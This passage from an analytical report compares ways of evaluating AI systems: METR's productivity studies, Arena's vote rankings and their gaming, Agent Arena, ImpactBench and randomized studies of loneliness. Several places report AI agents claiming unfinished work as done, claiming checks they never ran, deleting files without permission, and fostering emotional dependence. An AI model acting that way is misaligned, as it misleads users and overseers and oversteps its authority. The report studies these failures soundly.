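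In the pilot, participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants did not have to give up AI and could not hold back the tasks that suited it best. However, the result measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one. If Opus 4.6 saved time compared with working by hand, the total benefit of Fable 5 would be larger than 1.8 times, but the pilot had no group without AI to test this.

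The design also shares a limitation with benchmarks. A program's running time is easy to measure automatically and objectively, but much of a developer's work can't be measured this way. The slowdown in the first experiment occurred on code that had to satisfy other people on a large project.

### Estimates without a control group

METR has also tried cheaper methods, which produce much larger estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

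The speed-up from AI can differ from the value it adds because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold speed-up, but it adds little value if the project didn't need the display and the researcher would never have built it by hand.

Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first experiment were working more slowly with AI than without it. The survey covered different people and asked about value, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

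Using an AI judge's estimates instead of people's doesn't solve the problem, because the time a task would have taken without AI is still a guess. METR (2026) had a language model estimate this time for tasks in 5,305 records of work with Claude Code. The estimated time savings for the seven staff members ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher considers this a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

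Counting output avoids such guesses but doesn't measure what the output is worth. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In METR's first experiment, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, but they took longer to finish than they did without AI.

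METR later studied progress at Anthropic directly, using internal data, staff surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions.

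Data from many companies allow a better comparison because the companies adopted AI at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare how work changed at those that had adopted AI tools and those that hadn't yet. Coding became more productive, but without a matching rise in the companies' software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar finding, that developers with AI tools write much more code but their releases of new software don't increase as much.

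An experiment that times individual developers can leave out the work their colleagues do. METR's first experiment counted the time developers spent revising their code after a review, but not the time colleagues spent reviewing it.

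## Public votes and live agent sessions on Arena

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models. It began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, and now ranks agents as well as chatbots. METR's first experiment timed 16 developers, whereas Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June (Arena, 2026). That many votes can make random error very small, but they don't correct for errors that voters overlook, for who chooses to vote, or for which results companies choose to publish.

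### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the first 240,000 votes, from about 90,000 users. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people asked one thing and voted. The votes show which answer people preferred at the time, but not whether a recipe or piece of code later worked.

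Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength and estimates all the strengths together. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Arena then converts the strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. On that scale, a model with a lead of *D* points wins with probability

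P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The table gives the rates for other leads, ignoring ties. Its last column shows roughly how many direct votes between two models are needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the lead.

| Lead in points | Share of votes won | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
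| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

A laboratory study could detect a 100-point lead, but only a very large public site can reliably separate models that are 5 or 10 points apart. Arena's scale therefore addresses the objection that user studies are too small. However, a 10-point lead is a slight advantage, and the lower-ranked model still wins almost half the time.

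The formula lets Arena rank models that haven't been compared directly. If A leads B by 60 points and B leads C by 40, A should beat C 64% of the time. But a single score doesn't show how results differ between topics. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 on 30 requests per topic, and GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. Those rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points. The overall ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask, and Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. More votes from the same kind of visitor wouldn't make the ranking more relevant to a law firm or a call centre.

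### What voters reward

Many voters don't check the facts. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the comparisons that voters had already judged, looking up claims and spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

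These errors made the models look more alike. GPT-4-Turbo beat the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo in 76% of the visitors' votes, 83% of one student's and 89% of the other's. On the Elo scale, those shares correspond to leads of about 200, 270 and 370 points. The visitors and students ranked the two models in the same order, but the models were far apart, so this doesn't show that visitors' votes would correctly rank closer ones.

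Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If its judgments were right, the votes would be about as informative as a coin toss. But Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters, and Chiang and colleagues ran the site they were testing. Some disagreement is also a matter of taste. The students' blind review is better evidence because it also compares the reviewers' judgments with each other.

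In July 2026 Arena acknowledged that votes may not reflect accuracy and introduced an optional ranking that takes accuracy into account. AI agents with web search checked more than 2 million claims from models' answers. In text conversations, answers made five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

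Accuracy and votes were only weakly correlated. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. The optional ranking gives accuracy a weight of 25%, and a different weight could put a different model first. Votes can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

Voters also respond to presentation. *From Lists to Emojis* found that people and AI judges favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that models can climb rankings such as Arena's by using them. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

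Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena adjusts its ranking for this. They add style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a* − *cL*))

where *L* is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and *c* is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. The strengths *a* and *b* then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. With this adjustment, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

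The adjustment can overcorrect. If a longer answer wins because it explains more, the formula may attribute the win to its length instead of its content. An experiment that showed people the same answer with and without formatting could settle this, but Arena's analysis uses only the answers that models happened to give.

Arena later extended the adjustment to emojis and positive tone. xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. This suggests that voters like cheerful answers, which is similar to liking flattery but not the same. Arena cautions that tone may also be linked to answer quality.

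The experimental Llama 4 caused a dispute in April 2025. It ranked second on Arena, but users noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised the model to appeal to voters and should have made that clearer, and Arena changed its rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said soon afterwards that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy" (quoted in Willison, 2025). His remark is stronger evidence than the statistical adjustments because it comes from the company that did the tuning.

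### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), combines data on about 2 million Arena comparisons. It shows that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

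Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. This is correct but doesn't address the complaint that companies can pick their luckiest result. LMArena argues more convincingly that the effect is small. It calculates that after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, the gain is about 11 points and disappears as new votes arrive.

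A rough check gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores averages 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above the true value. A gain of 11 to 14 points raises the share of votes won from 50% to about 52%, which matters only among close competitors.

Companies can gain more by choosing among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error, which is about 34 points. Their simulations produced larger gains, but LMArena points out that those depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for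 10 versions in another.

LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. That is true if voters prefer the better version, and not one that merely has a more appealing style, such as more emojis. Collecting fresh votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but it would not remove an advantage in style, because new voters would like the style too.

Large companies also received more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena requests, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how public votes would change. Still, the experiment suggests that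 a model can get better at the kinds of requests made on Arena without getting better in general.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. For companies that tested more than 10 versions at once, it promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that LMArena permanently publish every private score.

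Arena also sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. It launched the service for businesses and AI developers in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million. In October, Arena (2026) announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $3.1 billion. Blind voting makes it hard for a payment to influence a single vote. But Arena decides how often each model appears, how many private tests it can accommodate and which adjustments the main ranking uses. These decisions affect its customers' positions, so Arena has a financial interest in them.

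### Voters' standards over time

Side-by-side votes have an advantage over star ratings because they can still compare models consistently when users become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

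A change in who votes can't fully explain the rise, because the same voters also became harsher. However, the researchers identified voters by IP address, which several people may share. Harder requests might explain part of the rise, but it also appeared on easy requests in English. Most likely, people got used to better models and expected more.

A company that tracks star ratings, like those OpenHands users gave their coding agents, could therefore see an unchanged agent's rating fall and wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse. Comparing two agents during the same period avoids this problem, whether each user sees both agents or the company randomly assigns each user one.

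### Agent Arena

Reading two chatbot answers takes a minute, but an agent may work for an hour and produce dozens of files. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, gives each user one agent instead of two to compare. Users bring their own tasks, such as debugging a program or preparing a spreadsheet, and can correct the agent as it works. The site randomly assigns the main model, which chooses the tools to use. Arena designed the method to randomise other components too, such as the tools and instructions, but the first rankings covered only the main model.

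For each signal of success, the effect of a model is

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

If users confirmed success in 70% of tasks with one model and 62% across all models, that model's effect would be +8 points. Arena weights the sessions so that models it assigns more often don't count more in the overall average. It originally combined five signals by averaging their effects.

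| Signal | What counts as a good result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click in the task is "approve" | Users' clicks |
| Praise or complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints | Analysis of users' messages |
| Response to corrections | The user accepts the agent's fix | Analysis of users' messages |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few further commands after a failed one | Tool logs |
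| Invented tools | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Tool logs |

Only the first signal is a direct verdict from the user. The next two also come from people, but software has to classify a message such as "this is broken" as a complaint. The last two don't depend on anyone's opinion, and a benchmark with simulated users could measure them too. Arena weighted the five equally, so 40% of the original score came from events that users may not have noticed.

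In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. The agents used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had counted nearly 1.8 million sessions with 49 models. The controlled studies of agents described so far are all much smaller.

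Random assignment makes the comparison fair for signals that Arena can record in every task, but less fair for signals that depend on an earlier mistake, such as how often an agent recovers after a user's correction or a failed command. A better agent may make mistakes only on hard tasks, so its recovery rate would be based only on those tasks. Suppose one agent makes 10 mistakes, all on hard tasks, and fixes 5 of them after users correct it, a rate of 50%. A second agent makes the same 10 mistakes and also fixes 5, but makes another 20 on easy tasks and fixes 18 of those. Its rate is 23 out of 30, or 77%, although it made three times as many mistakes and left seven unfixed instead of five.

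Arena also found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, and a user who believes the agent may click "approve". Arena's Alignment Index (dated 8 October in Arena's *Product Changelog*, 2026) tracks such deceptive claims, along with false attribution and actions the user didn't authorise. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Newer models generally did better, but even leading ones deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

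Arena revised its method on 18 November, and its *Coding Index* (2026) is dated 22 November. The index covers 69 models and combines task completion, praise or complaint, response to corrections, and reliability with commands. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on task completion alone, 1,346 to 1,338, so much of Fable 5.2's lead must come from the other signals. A buyer who cares mainly about finished work might prefer Sonnet 5.5, especially as the median task cost $8.38 with it and $33.11 with Fable 5.2.

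OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1,313, well behind Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's staff had also graded Fable 5.2's work higher, although the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Arena's scores need independent checks like this one, but a single agreement about two models could be a coincidence, and Epoch's tasks included much besides coding.

### Agents operating a computer

In *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues apply side-by-side voting to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A user chooses a Windows or Ubuntu machine and writes a task, such as uploading a CV to the messaging service Slack and sending it to the "Jobs" channel. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both, says which did better, and marks each as correct or incorrect.

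The study has 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents from 1,058 users. The researchers recruited 821 of them through Prolific and paid them. The users' tasks are more varied than those in a benchmark, but people paid to invent a task may not need it done.

The table compares the users' ranking of the five agents with those of three fixed benchmarks. OSWorld tests general computer use, and the other two test web browsing. The browsing benchmarks had no result for Claude Sonnet 4.

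| Agent | Users' votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The users' ranking differs from OSWorld's only in swapping Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5, although Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals". Users put the two agents 48 points apart, slightly more than the margin of error for such a gap, which is roughly 43 points with about 500 votes per agent. The users' ranking disagrees more clearly with the browsing benchmarks. Operator came first on WebVoyager but was 76 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the user votes.

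CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, shows a larger contrast. It completed 60.1% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, a record at the time, but users marked only 41.8% of its attempts as correct. The researchers found that it often used code for tasks that were easier to do on screen. The recordings also didn't show its coding errors, which made it harder for users to see what had gone wrong. The user figure is based on only 110 votes, so its margin of error is about 9 points.

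Correctness influenced votes the most. When both agents got the task right, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. The researchers didn't control how many questions the agents asked, so the pattern may partly reflect which tasks needed clarification.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the tasks explained why users' rankings differed from OSWorld's by splitting 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the similar tasks, as it does on OSWorld itself, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first on both sets. People judged both sets, so part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark's tasks. OSWorld's developers could reduce it by collecting tasks from users and still scoring them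 automatically.

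## Effects on users that appear only over weeks

Arena's votes and OpenHands' star ratings record what a user thinks after one answer or one session. Over many sessions, a person may also see less of their friends, come to feel unable to manage without a chatbot, or never learn a skill because the chatbot supplies the result. These effects are part of a system's quality too, but no single transcript contains them. Dependence and gaps in learning show up when people have to manage without the chatbot.

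A chatbot can please its users and still leave them worse off. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half of them held personal conversations with chatbots and the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness and less satisfaction with life than the others, and they ate more meals alone. The article gives no effect sizes, and a sample that large can reveal very small differences, so the harm may have been slight.

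### ImpactBench's simulated conversations

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) address such effects without participants. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and other institutions, drew on 26 benchmarks to define 809 measures of chatbot behavior. Of these, 460 cover helpful behavior, such as asking a student guiding questions, and 349 cover harmful behavior, such as encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from their parents. Each measure has three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, which makes 48,540 conversations across ten models.

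Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, with instructions to push the chatbot towards a failure. In one conversation, the user felt unheard because their sister had responded to their stress at work with unwanted advice. The user asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did. Gemini at first explained that an AI's responses differ from human understanding, but when the user persisted, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet" than a conversation with a flawed human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour being tested had occurred.

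On average, the models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The table gives the percentages for four of the models. Its last column covers only harmful behaviours related to emotional dependence, such as using pet names or claiming to understand the user uniquely well.

| Model | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, emotional dependence |
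|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 6 |

These figures don't measure how often the models behave badly in ordinary use, because most users aren't trying to provoke a failure. Some measures may also be faulty. All ten models failed every conversation on seven measures of whether a chatbot intrudes on the user's planning, and the researchers want to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

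The models did worst on learning, where they showed the helpful behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one case, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline, and the model eventually wrote the whole essay. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying on AI without guidance can reduce learning, so it is reasonable to count this as a failure, but a test with a simulated student can't measure the effect on learning itself.

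### What the experts' agreement validates

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and the AI judge agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Such a check was worthwhile, since language models playing customers had rated a customer-service agent as more humanlike than people did. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

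kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that chance would produce agreement in half the cases, so the judge did much better than guessing. The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind the 83.3%. A majority verdict normally needs several reviewers, and only 36 of the 162 reviewed conversations had more than one reviewer. If the 83.3% is 30 of those 36, its 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 92%.

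An error rate of one in six would still allow useful comparisons between models. Suppose the judge makes that many errors in both directions and for every model. A model with a true pass rate of *t* would then score

5/6 × *t* + 1/6 × (1 − *t*) = 1/6 + 2/3 × *t*

A true gap of 30 points between two models would appear as 20 points, but their order would stay the same. The order could change if the judge favoured some models over others. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models, and it came second to Terra, a related model, on both kinds of measure. Hong found that models preferred their own output in Epoch AI's tests, so repeating the scoring with another company's model as the judge would be a sensible check.

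On some measures, experts disagree too often for their verdicts to serve as a standard. In reviews of an earlier set of models, pairs of experts agreed 73.3% of the time on whether a chatbot had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy. They agreed only 44.4% of the time on whether to rate a chatbot pass, borderline or fail for teaching step by step instead of just giving the answer.

Even perfect agreement would validate only the labels. It would confirm that Gemini compared itself favourably with the user's sister, but not that people who read such replies call their sisters less often. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that a good score on supporting users' independence doesn't show that users become more independent, healthier or better at learning. They add that their conversations can't represent slow processes such as growing dependence or the loss of skills, and that connecting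 the scores to real outcomes is the essential next step.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Experiments with people can measure those outcomes directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

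The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants differed from each other at the start. The approximate confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's estimates and *p*-values.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
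| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Number of social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |

The estimated effect on loneliness is small, and the true effect could be close to zero. If the two groups started out equally lonely and loneliness follows a bell-shaped distribution, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect. The researchers found no significant change in participants' mood or general well-being.

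People who gave up AI for 14 days reported seeing others more often, but the average increase in time spent socializing wasn't statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues call the increase significant in their abstract, perhaps because the difference between the groups grew significantly over the two weeks. They also suggest that the extra social contact didn't reduce working time, but the interval for working time includes a modest reduction.

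Uneven dropout weakens the comparison. In the 14-day group, 86% of participants completed the experiment's final survey, against 74% in the one-day group, probably because the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropout, but no adjustment can account for every difference between people who stay and people who drop out. Participants also knew how long they had to go without AI, and those who expected a benefit may have reported one. Giving the control group one day without AI reduced this problem but couldn't remove it.

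The study also has a selection effect, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The people most dependent on it may have refused, just as some developers refused to work without AI in METR's second experiment. The effect on them could be larger or smaller than the effect on the participants.

Dependence is also hard to measure by asking people. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Records are better evidence than self-reports of how much people use a chatbot, but loneliness still has to be measured by asking people.

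### Different chatbots over four weeks

The deactivation experiment compares having AI assistants with not having them, so it can't show whether one chatbot is better for users than another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They found no significant effect of either the text or voice format or the type of conversation on loneliness, time spent with other people, dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

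This doesn't contradict the deactivation experiment, because everyone in the study used a chatbot, and it doesn't prove that design is unimportant. If the three versions had equal numbers of users, each comparison was between two groups of 327, with a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would narrow that margin, but the study could still have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

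People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they had. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. A survey that followed more than 2,000 people for a year, reported by 404 Media, found that heavier chatbot use predicted later loneliness and that loneliness predicted later chatbot use. In the deactivation experiment, heavy daily users didn't benefit more than light users from giving up AI, although they should have if each extra hour made people lonelier. People with older accounts did benefit more.

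Other experiments are even less able to detect differences between chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but with 183 participants it could have missed an effect two or three times as large as Zhao and colleagues' estimate. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* reports on 89 people who were encouraged to use one of four commercial chatbots for five weeks. If they were split evenly, each chatbot had about 22 users, far too few to rank the products.

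Experiments are also slow compared with the release of new models. Zhao and colleagues collected their data between May and July 2026 and published in November, after OpenAI had replaced its leading models. A benchmark can test a new model within days. ImpactBench therefore provides the comparison between models that developers need, while the experiments measure the outcomes that matter to users.

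### Testing whether the scores predict outcomes

ImpactBench's scores may not predict loneliness if chatbots make people lonelier mainly by replacing conversations with other people, because even good replies could then cause harm. Some participants in the deactivation experiment said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. A chatbot that gives an excellent recipe and avoids flattery and pet names could still replace a phone call to the user's mother. Zhao and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since fewer than 8% of the written comments mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

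A direct test would randomly assign people to models with very different scores and follow them for at least a month. ImpactBench's models have a wide enough range, scoring from 6% to 60% on avoiding the harmful behaviours linked to emotional dependence. Participants would use their assigned model through identical websites that hid its name, and a browser extension would block other assistants. The researchers would measure loneliness, dependence and time with other people before, during and after the experiment. They would also give students an exam to take without AI, to measure learning.

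Comparing only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 would not be enough, because they differ in much more than their tendency to encourage dependence. If one gives worse answers, people may use it less and see their friends more, which would make it look better for them. Including all ten models would show whether outcomes improve as scores rise. The researchers could also give two groups the same model, but instruct it in one group not to flatter users or urge them to come back. If ImpactBench confirmed that the instructions changed the model's behaviour, any difference in loneliness would be due to that change.

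The differences between chatbots are probably smaller than the effect of giving up AI. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which is half of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for loneliness. That is roughly the size of each half of the French experiment, so it is possible but expensive. Researchers would also have to choose in advance which scores should predict which outcomes. If they tried all 809 measures, about 40 would appear to predict loneliness by chance at the 5% level.

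If higher scores went with better outcomes, developers could use the benchmark to screen similar models without waiting a month for each result. If a large study found almost no relation between the two, training chatbots to avoid flattery and pet names would do little to reduce loneliness, and developers would have to consider which human contacts their products replace.

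## Sample size, cost and repeatability of user studies

Detecting a small difference in loneliness between two chatbots requires 6,300 people per group, a study few developers could afford. Even an ordinary comparison of success rates can take thousands of conversations. Defenders of benchmarks add that user studies cost too much, that companies replace the models before the results arrive, and that other researchers often can't repeat the findings. These objections are serious, but benchmarks share several of these problems, and a small study can still find faults that a large benchmark misses.

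### Conversations needed to compare two agents

Suppose one agent succeeds in 60% of conversations and another in 65%. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed with each agent is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

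where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen significance level and power. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by its square.

The table also shows the cost of testing both agents, assuming about $6 for a conversation with a person and 10 cents for one with a simulated user, in line with the costs in *SimulatorArena*.

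| Success rates | Conversations per agent | Cost with people | Cost with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | $960 | $16 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | $4,200 | $70 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | $17,640 | $294 |
| 60% and 61% | 37,500 | $450,000 | $7,500 |

A study that is too small can also overstate the difference between two agents. With 50 conversations per agent, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 70% is only about 18%. The observed difference would have to reach about 19 points to be significant, so a study that did detect the better agent would show nearly twice its true advantage of 10 points.

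Several conversations with one participant provide less information than the same number with different people, because someone who writes vague messages probably does so every time. If each person has *m* conversations and the results of any two by the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many conversations as it would with one per person. With four conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.6 times as many, or about 2,350 per agent. The study would need 588 people per agent instead of 1,470, so repeated tasks are worthwhile when recruiting is the main difficulty.

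Researchers can have each participant use both agents, which largely cancels out differences between people, although participants may learn from the first agent how to handle the second. Statistical predictions such as PULSE's do little to reduce the number of ratings needed unless they are accurate.

### Benchmarks with few tasks

τ-bench has 165 tasks. If an agent succeeds on 60% of them in a single run, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 165), or about 7.5 points either way. A benchmark of this size can't reliably separate agents that are 5 points apart any more than a user study with 165 independent conversations can.

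Benchmarks have the advantage that every agent attempts the same tasks. If two agents get different results on 30% of the tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 8.4 points, compared with 10.6 for separate sets of tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would still take about 940 tasks, nearly six times as many as τ-bench has.

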